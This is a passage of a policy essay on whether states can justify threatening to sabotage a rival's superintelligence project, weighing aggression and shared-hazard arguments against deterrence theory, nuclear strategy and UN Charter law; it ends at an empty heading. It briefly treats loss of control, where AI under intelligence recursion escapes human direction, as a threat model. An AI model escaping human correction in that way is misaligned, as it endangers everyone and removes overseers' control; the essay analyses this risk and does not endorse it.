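# Aggression or Shared Hazard: Justifying Threats Against a Rival's Superintelligence Project

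## Threats against a project on a rival's own territory

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project is warning that it will disable the project unless the rival stops or changes it. The idea entered strategic debate in March 2025, when Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, published the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Much of the debate since then has been about whether such threats would work, but a separate question is whether a state could justify making one. That question hardly arises for most deterrent threats, because they are threats to respond to an attack. A sabotage threat is made against work that people do inside another country's borders, and that work may have harmed nobody when the threat is made.

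The developing state is the state on whose territory the project is located, whether a government or a company runs it. The threatening state is the one that says it will sabotage the project unless the developing state meets its demand. Sabotage means any act meant to disable or set back the project, from covert interference to a physical strike on a data centre.

### Superintelligence and the two fears about it

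Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research, planning and weapons design. Strategists worry most about reaching it through intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. AI already helps people do AI research, but in a recursion it would work without them, so the pace would no longer depend on how fast human researchers can think. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after a recursion begins. One of those critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave rivals almost no time to react.

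The first fear is that the developing state gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers. A country that merely has a better army cannot dictate to a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could still destroy its cities. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could, perhaps because its AI had found a way to intercept or disable the rival's weapons. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons to doubt that an early superintelligence could do this: governments can cut nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a disarming attack that missed a few dozen warheads would have failed. Delaney also points out that the size of the lead matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, since a state that gets there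 a week before its rivals gains little if they stay nearly level. A state that tries to use AI to gain a lead other states could not resist is making a bid for dominance.

The second fear is loss of control, in which no human can reliably direct, correct or stop a powerful AI system. People disagree about how likely this is. If it happened, the state developing the system would have no advantage to exploit and would be in the same danger as everyone else.

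### The parts of a threat

In an ordinary deterrent threat, a small state facing a large state's massed troops might announce that it will answer an invasion with missile strikes on the invader's bases. The trigger is the event that sets off the response, here the first troops crossing the border. The demand is what the target must do to avoid that response, which is to keep its army at home. The penalty is the missile strikes. The assurance is the promise, stated or implied, that the penalty will not follow if the target meets the demand. The justification is whatever entitles the small state to fire missiles at another country. Here it is self-defence against an armed attack, which is too obvious to need stating.

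Studies of deterrence have dwelt on whether the target will believe in the penalty. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, observed that fighting abroad takes military capability, while persuading others that one would fight takes something more: a state has to have the intention, sometimes has to acquire it deliberately, and has to communicate it. The assurance does as much of the work. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, expresses this as a subtraction. The deterrent value of a threat is proportional to

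P(penalty if the target provokes) − P(penalty if it does not).

Suppose the target thinks it has an 80% chance of being attacked if it defies the threat and a 10% chance if it complies, a difference of 70 percentage points. The threatening state then moves its forces forward and uses fiercer language, and the target raises its estimates to 90% and 60%. The threat is now more believable, but its deterrent value has fallen by more than half, to 30 points, because complying now reduces the target's risk by much less.

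The political scientist Reid Pauly argues that the steps that make a threat credible tend to undermine the promise that goes with it. He calls this the assurance dilemma in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), and reads even the Cuban missile crisis this way. The United States threatened to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove its own missiles from Turkey, but it also pledged not to invade if the Soviet missiles left. Pauly sides with a minority of historians and political scientists in arguing that the pledge mattered more than the offer to remove the missiles from Turkey, because Khrushchev was preparing to accept without the missile trade.

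Myerson's paper suggests that the legal and moral justification for a threat is connected to how the threat works. A state keeps its word partly to protect its reputation, which depends on the opinion of others. The most useful judges are independent states that neither obey the threatening state nor wish it ill. They have to decide whether the target crossed the line and whether the response was appropriate. No wording can define that line exactly, so Myerson advises stating the conditions as general principles and relying on a sympathetic audience to interpret them. The obvious source of those principles is the threat's justification. If outsiders cannot tell why a state claims the right to strike, they cannot tell when it has exceeded that right. Myerson adds that strong states have the most trouble convincing others of their restraint, so a record of complying with the law on force may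 help the strongest states most.

### From an invasion to a data centre

The first difference between deterring an invasion and deterring a superintelligence project is that the project offers a less clear trigger. An invasion begins when troops cross a border, whereas AI developers buy chips, train successively larger models, and hand over a little more of the research each time. Delaney contrasts a nuclear strike, which is a discrete event, with recursion, which is gradual, and warns that a developing state could add computing capacity in increments too small to provoke a response. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, points to limited visibility as well as unclear red lines. Satellites can photograph an army but not a decision to let AI systems run the next round of experiments unattended. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*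 makes this lack of visibility its main objection to the scheme.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work even if the line is somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. The example is suggestive at best, because rivals may have spared the grid for other reasons and an attack on a grid may be easier to recognise than a recursion.

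The demand is also harder to frame, because the threatening state must decide whom to address and what exactly should stop. Delaney notes that independent private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. A foreign threat may therefore reach a government that neither ordered nor directs the project, while the company concerned may be thinking about customers and not about world power. Delaney does expect Washington to take a larger part once sabotage begins. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed by the same team published in TIME the week of the paper's release, describes AI as touching nearly every domain, from medicine to finance to defence. Unlike a tank division on a border, which has few peaceful uses, a data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army at once, and a demand to close it covers all of them.

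The problem with the penalty is that it resembles the demand. A state developing superintelligence that suffers sabotage loses the project, which it would also lose by giving in, whereas an invader that suffers missile strikes loses something other than the land it wanted. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, concluded that a determined state might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this conclusion in order to answer it.

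Suppose, for illustration, that the project is worth 100 to the developing state and that sabotage has a 70% chance of destroying it. If the threatening state demands an end to all advanced AI work, the developing state gets 0 by complying and an average of 30 by defying, so it defies. If the demand is only to stay out of intelligence recursion, and the remaining AI work is worth 60, the developing state gets 60 by complying and still averages 30 by defying, provided that successful sabotage would also destroy the ordinary work. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly would tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, rather than to all of a rival's AI work, so that even a state determined to race has a reason to choose safer methods.

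The assurance is also weaker. Anyone can see that an army has complied when it stays in barracks, but a halted project still has its chips, staff and trained models, and could resume work next week. The threatening state therefore has a motive to keep its means of sabotage in place, or to use them while they still work, and the developing state knows this. The assurance is weaker still if the threatening state has its own project, because it could easily use the halt to overtake the developing state. Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke escalation if it sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, and that the United States would find a slowdown more acceptable if China accepted one too.

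A state that threatens a project on a rival's own territory lacks the ready justification that an invasion would provide, because nobody has crossed a border or fired a shot. It needs an argument that it may use force first, on foreign soil, against something that may be legal there.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. In MAIM, states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Part of it is a forecast: the authors expect great powers to behave like this whether or not anyone recommends it. The other part is advice on how to make the resulting stand-off less dangerous. Wildeford complained that the paper left it unclear which of the two it meant. Delaney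 reads it as defending both, and breaks the forecast into three steps, with China as the threatening state for the sake of illustration:

1. China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70%.
2. Expecting that, China acts, and sets American AI back by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60%).

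Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps gives roughly a one-in-four chance that the forecast comes true. These figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show where a sceptic could disagree. None of the steps concerns whether China would be in the right.

The advice in MAIM is more moderate than the name suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja list escalation ladders (graded responses, so a mild one can serve as a warning before a severe one), talks between states to clarify red lines, and arrangements for inspecting one another's projects. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that states should build data centres away from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify more firmly. The TIME op-ed pairs MAIM with controls on the spread of AI chips and with investment in American industry.

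MAIM differs from MAD in that a state acts before the danger arrives, rather than promising to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, but the term is open to challenge. Preemptive force answers an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force answers a danger expected later, and the difference matters a good deal in law. The proposal's supporters have used both terms, "preemptive sabotage" in the TIME op-ed and "preventive sabotage" in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. "Preventive" is the accurate term when the target is still years from superintelligence.

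States also have alternatives to threats. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of the "threats of preventative war" named in its subtitle. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the race to each side's expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" and recommend that the United States become resilient enough to ride out the transition. If either policy would work, a state that makes threats will find it harder to claim that it had no choice.

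### Two branches, two wrongs

The case for MAIM rests on the claim that a state about to build superintelligence threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and can dominate them. The newsletter says that "either outcome endangers that state's rivals" and infers that the rivals would probably threaten sabotage or carry it out. The TIME op-ed applies the same argument to China, saying that the United States would face an existential threat "regardless of whether" Beijing could control what it was building.

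This is sound enough as a forecast, because a government that fears for its survival need not work out which disaster is coming before it acts. The second branch is disputable, since a state might keep control and then behave with restraint, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could not count on it. They say an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

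The claim establishes danger, but danger alone does not justify force. A state can be in danger from a neighbour that has done nothing wrong, such as one whose economy and army grow faster than its own. To justify force, the threatening state has to identify something the developing state is doing that others need not tolerate. The answer differs between the two branches, and the paper does not distinguish them.

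If the developing state keeps control of the superintelligence, other states' complaint is about domination. The aggression argument holds that a bid for dominance wrongs other states as an attack does, so a threat against it is self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja even say that states could treat such a bid as an act of war. The complaint depends on what the developing state intends, or at least on what it will be able to do to others, and the states that have this complaint are those that would have to submit.

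If the feared outcome is loss of control, the complaint against the project is recklessness. Under the hazard argument, a rival may stop the project because losing control of it would endanger everyone, whatever its owner intends. The developing state's own citizens also have grounds to object and so, as Hendrycks and Khoja remark, do its allies. But the same argument gives everyone endangered by the threatening state's own project grounds to object to that project, so a government that runs an intelligence recursion at home can hardly forbid one abroad on grounds of safety.

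A concession that addresses one complaint can leave the other in place or even strengthen it. If the developing state lets in inspectors and proves that its system does exactly what its operators tell it, the hazard argument loses most of its force, but the aggression argument gains some, because an obedient superintelligence is a better instrument of conquest. If the state instead renounces any military use and shares control with its rivals, it largely meets the charge of aggression but does nothing to make the system safer. A state that faces both complaints under a single threat of sabotage cannot tell which concession would lift the threat, or whether any would.

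Pauly found the same problem in real cases. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders believed that foreign governments had tied the nuclear demand to the demand to end apartheid, so conceding on nuclear weapons alone would bring no relief from sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration had separated the nuclear demands, and the penalties attached to them, from those over missiles and foreign policy. Separation was not the only cause in Iran's case, since other conditions had also changed, including an Israeli decision against air strikes. Still, both cases suggest that a state making threats over two complaints should keep them separate.

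It might answer that a real project poses both dangers at once and that it should not have to choose. Chances of disaster do add up, and a state may fairly count both. It is much less clear that rights to use force add up in the same way. If a bid for dominance gives no right to strike, and a shared hazard gives none either, a project that is a little of each does not obviously create one. Each argument has to stand by itself first, and anyone judging a threat of this kind therefore has a series of questions to answer:

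1. Does a bid for dominance wrong other states in the way that an armed attack does?
2. If so, do the law and the ethics of war allow force against it before the bid succeeds?
3. Could the project escape control, and would the harm reach people outside the developing state?
4. If so, may one state remove that hazard by force, on its own judgement?
5. Which of the two dangers does this particular project pose, and how likely is each?
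6. Do the trigger, the demand, the penalty and the assurance fit the justification that the threatening state has given?
7. Which justification, if either, have governments and their advisers put forward in their own words?

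## Setting out the charge of aggression

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the first of these questions: "Pursuing ASI [artificial superintelligence] dominance can be considered an act of war." They stop short of saying that it is one. But they add that threatening such a project with sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable," which is a claim about what a state is justified in doing as well as a forecast of what frightened governments will do.

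Their reasons are spread over several headings. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. A state in sole possession of superintelligence would have overwhelming power over other states.
2. That power could undo nuclear deterrence, so a rival's nuclear weapons would not save it.
3. Rivals could not rely on any promise to use the power with restraint.
4. Rivals that wait until the state has superintelligence lose the chance to resist.
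5. A state that pursues sole possession is therefore already coercing its rivals.
6. Sabotaging its project, or threatening to, is therefore defence.

The first four premises are forecasts, which evidence can support or weaken. The fifth is a moral claim, and it follows from the forecasts only with a further principle about what states owe one another.

### Who is coercing whom

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They apply the description instead to the pursuit of total dominance, and see the threat of sabotage as an effort to keep some balance of power.

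The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A threat of sabotage is plainly unilateral, because one government decides on it, and coercive, because it works through fear. But a householder's warning to a burglar is also unilateral and coercive, and it isn't aggression. Whether the threat of sabotage is aggression depends on who wronged whom first, which depends on what each state was entitled to at the start. The saboteur commits the first wrong if every state may do as it likes with the computers on its own soil, but the developing state does if every state is entitled to a world in which no rival can overpower it.

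Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the latter kind of entitlement when they appeal to a balance of power. They presumably think a shift in the balance is a wrong only if it is large enough to end resistance, since China's economic growth since the 1980s shifted the balance a long way and gave nobody a right to bomb Chinese factories. Their argument therefore depends heavily on the forecasts.

Another weakness of their reply is that a state that already leads could use it too. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They judged such a war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly than as an attempt to prevent one. A government preserving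 its monopoly could make nearly the same argument as above, claiming that the runner-up is bidding for dominance, that its promises are worthless, and that waiting is fatal. The sabotage would look the same from outside, but it would leave the saboteur with a monopoly. So an appeal to the balance of power can justify sabotage only if the saboteur does not end up with the monopoly it claimed to be preventing.

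The RAND authors also argued, in Mazarr's later summary of their commentary, that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM as policy, but it does less to support the charge of aggression. A state that accuses another of something like an armed attack needs evidence, even if every state in the race lacks it.

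### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, from "strategic monopoly", in which nobody can resist. The aggression argument depends on strategic monopoly, because a nuclear-armed rival can still refuse the demands of a state that has only subnuclear dominance.

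The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the monopoly in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that an AGI's owner would need either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to escape nuclear deterrence.

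A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of separate steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the operation against the real target. If a strike took a thousand independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only about 37%. Real planners would build in redundancy, so the figure only illustrates how small risks accumulate. Fearon adds that even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the odds, because there would be no test data, and that the target could add decoys to make the problem harder. A cyberattack on command systems might avoid the need for missiles, but its effects would probably be temporary, and the target can isolate those systems more thoroughly than states do now.

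Defence is harder still, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part as a response to American work on those defences. States could also smuggle small devices into a rival's territory in advance. One of Fearon's colleagues suggests that if AI made submarines detectable in the oceans, those carrying ballistic missiles could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

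Sudden wealth would not make up the difference either. The United States has a far larger economy than North Korea and thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes can therefore hold out against one that is much stronger. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance "is not an existential threat" to the United States, given American nuclear deterrence and the likelihood of several centres of power.

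Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces, and that the measures states took in response might themselves be dangerous. He also concedes that AI could help a state seize land from a country without nuclear weapons, or marginal territory from one that has them. And he accepts that his whole argument would fail if AI allowed something like reliable mind control.

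Hendrycks and Khoja's essay came out in the same month and does not respond to Fearon, but it suggests a reply. They put less weight on any particular superweapon than on the ability to field new ones faster than anyone else. Decoys, new submarines and better-isolated command systems all take years to build, and a state that has fallen behind would have to choose among them before it knew what they had to withstand. Fearon accepts that how quickly a state could build such countermeasures would depend on politics and organisation. Still, several of them use old technology, and a worried state can start on them now.

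Fearon also objects to how people argue for the monopoly. If they may assume that AI can do anything physics allows, they can always invent a threat that nothing can counter, and then the only rational policy is to destroy all such work immediately, everywhere. This is awkward for a government trying to justify sabotage, because it would have to destroy its own work too.

Present evidence favors Fearon's argument about large, well-protected nuclear forces, at least against an early superintelligence. A country with a few dozen vulnerable warheads has more reason to worry. The argument offers no reassurance to the 180 or so states without nuclear weapons, although most of them could not resist a determined nuclear power today.

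### How large a lead, and how sudden

Sole possession also requires a lead, and Wildeford and Delaney give two reasons, besides nuclear deterrence, to doubt that any state would have a decisive one. First, progress might never jump suddenly. Writing in 2025, they put China only about six months behind the United States, with capabilities advancing at a pace that others could adjust to. Second, a rival might steal a model it could not build, because a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are files that a spy can copy.

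Theft helps less than it seems to if the thief is short of chips. Delaney notes that China might not be competitive even with the same models. The reply to the point about jumps is intelligence recursion. An unsigned comment defending MAIM beneath Wildeford's essay argues that when research speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on doing a decade's research in a year, or in a month. A six-month head start over a rival would give a state about five years of research at today's pace if it worked at the slower of those rates, and sixty years if it worked at the faster one.

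Mazarr disputes the assumption behind such calculations that a single moment will give one state the means to impose its will on the rest. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps, unevenly across fields and by different technical routes. He also argues that some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complex for more intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Even where the gains are real, scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make products, which may take years.

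The disagreement is largely about bottlenecks. Doing sixty years of research in six months gives a state an enormous advantage if the product is software, such as a cyberweapon, but a much smaller one, for a while, if the product is a missile shield that the state must build and deploy across a continent. Mazarr concedes that a single sharp threshold that confronted a state with strategic defeat would change the case. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot stake their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. That is a good reason for a government to watch closely and protect its weapons, but a weaker reason to attack, because an attack would stake other people's lives on the companies being right.

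### Promises and waiting

The premise about promises is the hardest to dispute. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change where it thought a government was challenging its core interests, and that the usual international pressures could not make it keep its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage. One remedy Delaney considers is to build the promise into the AI. The United States could specify that the system must refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. A government might well be unwilling to accept such a strict constraint, and its rivals would need some way to check that it had.

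But a state whose promise of restraint is unreliable will not necessarily attack. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which lets a state get its way with almost no chance of failure, from an overwhelming one, which lets it do so with almost no loss to itself. A state with only a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone because it would rather trade with them, or because a few surviving warheads could still reach its cities. It might also move against a rival to stop it from ever catching up. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet Union did not trust American restraint and built its own bomb.

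Moscow's choice also bears on waiting. Rivals can try to catch up, steal the technology, or make their own deterrent harder to defeat, whereas the argument assumes that they must either strike early or submit later. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put it to better use themselves. Rivals who wait lose the chance to resist only if all these courses fail.

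Hendrycks and Khoja make a narrower point that still holds. Frontier AI today depends on huge data centres that are difficult to hide or bury, and on supply chains that powerful states could block. A state developing superintelligence would protect the easiest targets first if it had time to harden its project. A rival that waits may therefore keep its nuclear weapons but lose the option of limited sabotage, which would leave it with worse choices.

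### Beliefs that need not be true

Leaders may act on these premises even if the premises are false. Mueller argues that for deterrence and stability, decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more than how soon it will arrive or what it will do. A government convinced that a rival is about to gain lasting supremacy has a strong incentive to attack, even if it is mistaken. Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, though he judged in 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing yet saw the race this way.

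A state's sincere alarm supports the forecast in MAIM, but it doesn't support the charge of aggression. A man who shoots a postman he sincerely believes is a burglar may deserve some leniency, but his belief doesn't make the postman a burglar. If sincere alarm were enough, the most easily frightened government would have the widest right to attack. The state making the threat has to show that its fear is well founded. To support the charge, it also has to show something about its rival's behaviour.

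### From helplessness to attack

Suppose the forecasts are all correct. The state developing superintelligence will soon be able to overpower its rivals, and they can neither trust it nor safely wait. Is that state already coercing them?

Uruguay could not resist a determined attack by the United States and has no way to enforce an American promise of restraint, yet few people would call the American arsenal an act of war against Uruguay. If being unable to resist a stronger state were enough to make that state an aggressor, most countries would for decades have had a right to sabotage the great powers' weapons programmes.

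A defender of the argument might answer that the American arsenal leaves Uruguay no less able to resist than before, whereas a bid for dominance would take away China's or Russia's present ability to resist. That difference is real, but relying on it makes the complaint belong mainly to great powers, and makes the right at stake look like a right to remain a great power. A more attractive answer would condemn unaccountable power over others even when nobody abuses it, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. On that view, both the existing inequality and a bid for dominance are wrong. The position is serious, but the injustice it identifies falls short of an attack, and the two may call for different remedies.

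Hendrycks and Khoja admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to move in their favour. They argue that norms "adapt to strategic realities", citing mutual assured destruction, which would have seemed absurd in 1930. Wildeford and Delaney write that most people regard training an AI system as normal and legitimate and a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable, and that MAIM would need people to believe something close to the reverse.

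Mutual assured destruction shows that strategic norms can change quickly, but not that they will change toward accepting sabotage. Governments came to accept a threat to retaliate, whereas MAIM would require them to accept a first strike. Even if people do come to accept an act, it does not follow that they should. Hendrycks and Khoja say it will be easy for states to justify sabotage once the norms have shifted, which suggests that it was not easy in 2025. Until then, whatever the UN definition of aggression turns out to cover, a threatening state would be accusing its rival under a rule that the rival never accepted and may not know about.

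### What counts as a bid

Calling something a "bid", or writing as the TIME op-ed does of a state that "attempts to seize AI supremacy", implies that somebody is trying to bring it about. The forecasts in the argument describe only what a state with superintelligence would be able to do. The word "bid" conflates the capability that a project would confer, the aim that its leaders declare, and their conduct, meaning what they do with the project and to their rivals. One of these can be present without the others.

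A commercial laboratory that is close to automating its research may have as much capability as any government. Its stated aim is to sell products and advance science, and much of its conduct fits that aim, since it sells access to customers in many countries. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He is describing what a lead could do, and a rival cannot tell from this alone what the company or its government would do with one. A company also has no army, so it becomes an instrument of conquest mainly if a government takes it over or directs its work. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American laboratory. The charge of aggression against such a laboratory is therefore weak until its relations with the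 state change. Signs of change would include military command of the project, sudden secrecy, or cutting off foreigners' access while the system is used to develop weapons.

When a government openly pursues a monopoly through a crash programme, like the one Hendrycks and colleagues discuss on the model of the Manhattan Project, its rival need not guess at the aim. Benevolent purposes do little to answer the charge of aggression. Wildeford and Delaney observe that by accepting MAIM the United States might give up the chance to use AI to make the world order "more liberal and democratic", but a government in Beijing could reasonably fear that very outcome. Even so, a declared aim is not yet an attack, and politicians often promise dominance when they mean a lead in the market. The charge becomes strong when the state also interferes with other countries' projects, for example by sabotage, because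 keeping a monopoly requires stopping others from catching up. The same description fits the state making the threats if it runs its own programme while sabotaging everyone else's.

An allied consortium might have more capability than either, since it could pool the chips and scientists of a dozen countries. Its declared aim might be safety or shared benefit. Among its members the charge of aggression largely disappears, because each has access to the system and perhaps a veto over its use. To an outsider, however, the consortium can look just like a national monopoly, only shared by several states. Members with vetoes may restrain one another in a way that a single state cannot match, but this reassures the outsider only if some of them would object to using the system against it. The consortium's membership policy is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its charter. The outsider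 can hardly claim that the consortium is trying to subjugate it if it is offered entry with real access and a say over use. If the consortium instead excludes the outsider on principle and works to keep it behind, the outsider's complaint is much like the one against the crash programme.

The comment beneath Wildeford's essay proposes a simpler test, treating any attempt at recursion as the bid because recursion could open an unbridgeable gap. This test has the advantage of judging states by conduct they can choose to avoid. But it is too broad, because a state that ran a recursion with its rivals' inspectors present and shared the results would not be seeking sole possession.

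### Reading intent from capability

The charge of aggression is flawed when the accuser treats what a project could do as proof of what its owner intends. One test is whether the accuser would accept anything the developing state did as evidence of innocence. If the accuser treats openness as boasting, secrecy as concealment and promises as lies, the accusation rests on capability alone and no behaviour could rebut it.

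Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project, ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation despite earlier escalations, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". But a state that expects sabotage has good reason to protect its data centres, whatever it intends to do with them. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody can gain by striking first. A government that followed his advice for purely defensive reasons would be doing one of the things that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as evidence of belligerence.

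Some invented figures illustrate why hardening a project is weak evidence of aggression. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a project is a bid for dominance. Suppose also that, under threat of sabotage, a state seeking dominance would harden its project 90% of the time, and an innocent state 80% of the time. Seeing the project hardened should raise the rival's estimate to only about 22%. Now suppose the rival offers mutual inspection, opening its own data centres on the same terms. If a state seeking dominance would refuse 80% of the time and an innocent state 20% of the time, a refusal would raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

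Hendrycks and Khoja include refusal of transparency in their list, and it deserves most of the weight they give to the whole list. How much it deserves depends on the terms offered. Almost any government would refuse to show its most valuable technology to a rival that will show nothing in return and has already begun sabotaging it.

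## Testing the charge of aggression in law and just war theory

A state that uses force in self-defence must report it to the UN Security Council at once. A government that bombed a rival's data centre would have to say in that report what attack it was defending itself against. If the rival had only been training AI models within its own borders, the government's case would depend on the claim that a bid for dominance is itself an attack. States have made similar arguments about reactors and growing armies, and lawyers and philosophers have answered them.

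### Threats of force under the UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The Security Council may authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution, so a state threatening one of their projects cannot expect authorisation. That leaves Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

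Because Article 2(4) covers threats, a state can break the law by threatening force before it has damaged anything. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat to use force is unlawful if using that force in the stated circumstances would be unlawful. A small state that threatens missile strikes on an invader's bases passes this test, since the strikes would be self-defence. A state that threatens to bomb a data centre if training continues passes only if continued training would entitle it to drop the bombs, even if it hopes that the threat alone will be enough.

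The opinion also helps the state developing superintelligence. *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*, a Just Security critique of the American legal case for attacking Iran in 2026, notes that the Court declined to hold that possessing nuclear weapons is in itself an unlawful threat of force. It is then hard to argue that having a half-built AI system is such a threat.

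### Whether building something can be an attack

The UN General Assembly took more than twenty years and four special committees to agree on a definition of aggression. Its *Definition of Aggression* (1974) defines aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence. It lists seven acts that qualify when committed against another state: invading or occupying it, bombarding its territory or using any other weapons against it, blockading its ports, attacking its armed forces, keeping troops there in breach of the terms it set, letting a third state attack it from one's own territory, and sending armed bands to fight there.

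All seven acts listed in the Definition involve armed forces or armed bands operating in or against another state. Training an AI system at home resembles none of them, but a missile strike on a data centre fits the item on bombardment almost exactly. The Definition also rules out any political, economic or military justification for aggression, so a state whose strike was aggression could not justify it by citing the danger of domination.

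The list is open-ended, and the Security Council may decide that other acts count. Wilmshurst, in an introductory note also titled *Definition of Aggression*, notes that the Council has rarely if ever used the text for this, and that lawyers dispute whether all of it binds states as customary law. An accuser could therefore argue that the list is out of date. But the power to extend it lies with the Council, where the states most likely to develop superintelligence hold vetoes.

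The International Court of Justice has also faced an argument close to the inference from capability to intent. In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It justified this partly by claiming that Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive and proved aggressive intent. In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Court declined to examine that claim because international law doesn't limit a sovereign state's armaments, except through rules the state has accepted by treaty or otherwise.

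If a state may build as many tanks as it likes, it may presumably build a system that designs drugs and might one day design weapons. A defender of the aggression argument could answer that the judges were thinking of arms that other arms can balance, and that nobody had asked them about a capability that would end every rival's power to resist. That is a good reason for states to negotiate a new rule, but it doesn't show that they already have one. Under the Court's exception, if the great powers agreed by treaty to stay out of intelligence recursion, a state that began one would be breaking the law, but that breach would still fall short of an attack.

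Article 51 refers to an attack that "occurs", but the United States and some other governments also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They usually cite the diplomatic letters that followed Britain's destruction of the *Caroline*, an American steamer, in 1837. Under the formula in those letters, the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even this position is contested, and Senaratne and Mahingoda point out in *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* that the International Court has never expressly endorsed self-defence before an attack.

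The *Caroline* formula would permit force against a state that had superintelligence and was about to use it to disable a rival's nuclear forces, but not against one still training the system. MAIM is meant to act during training. The law therefore protects states against AI-enabled conquest only at a stage when, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, protection may have become useless.

### Covert sabotage

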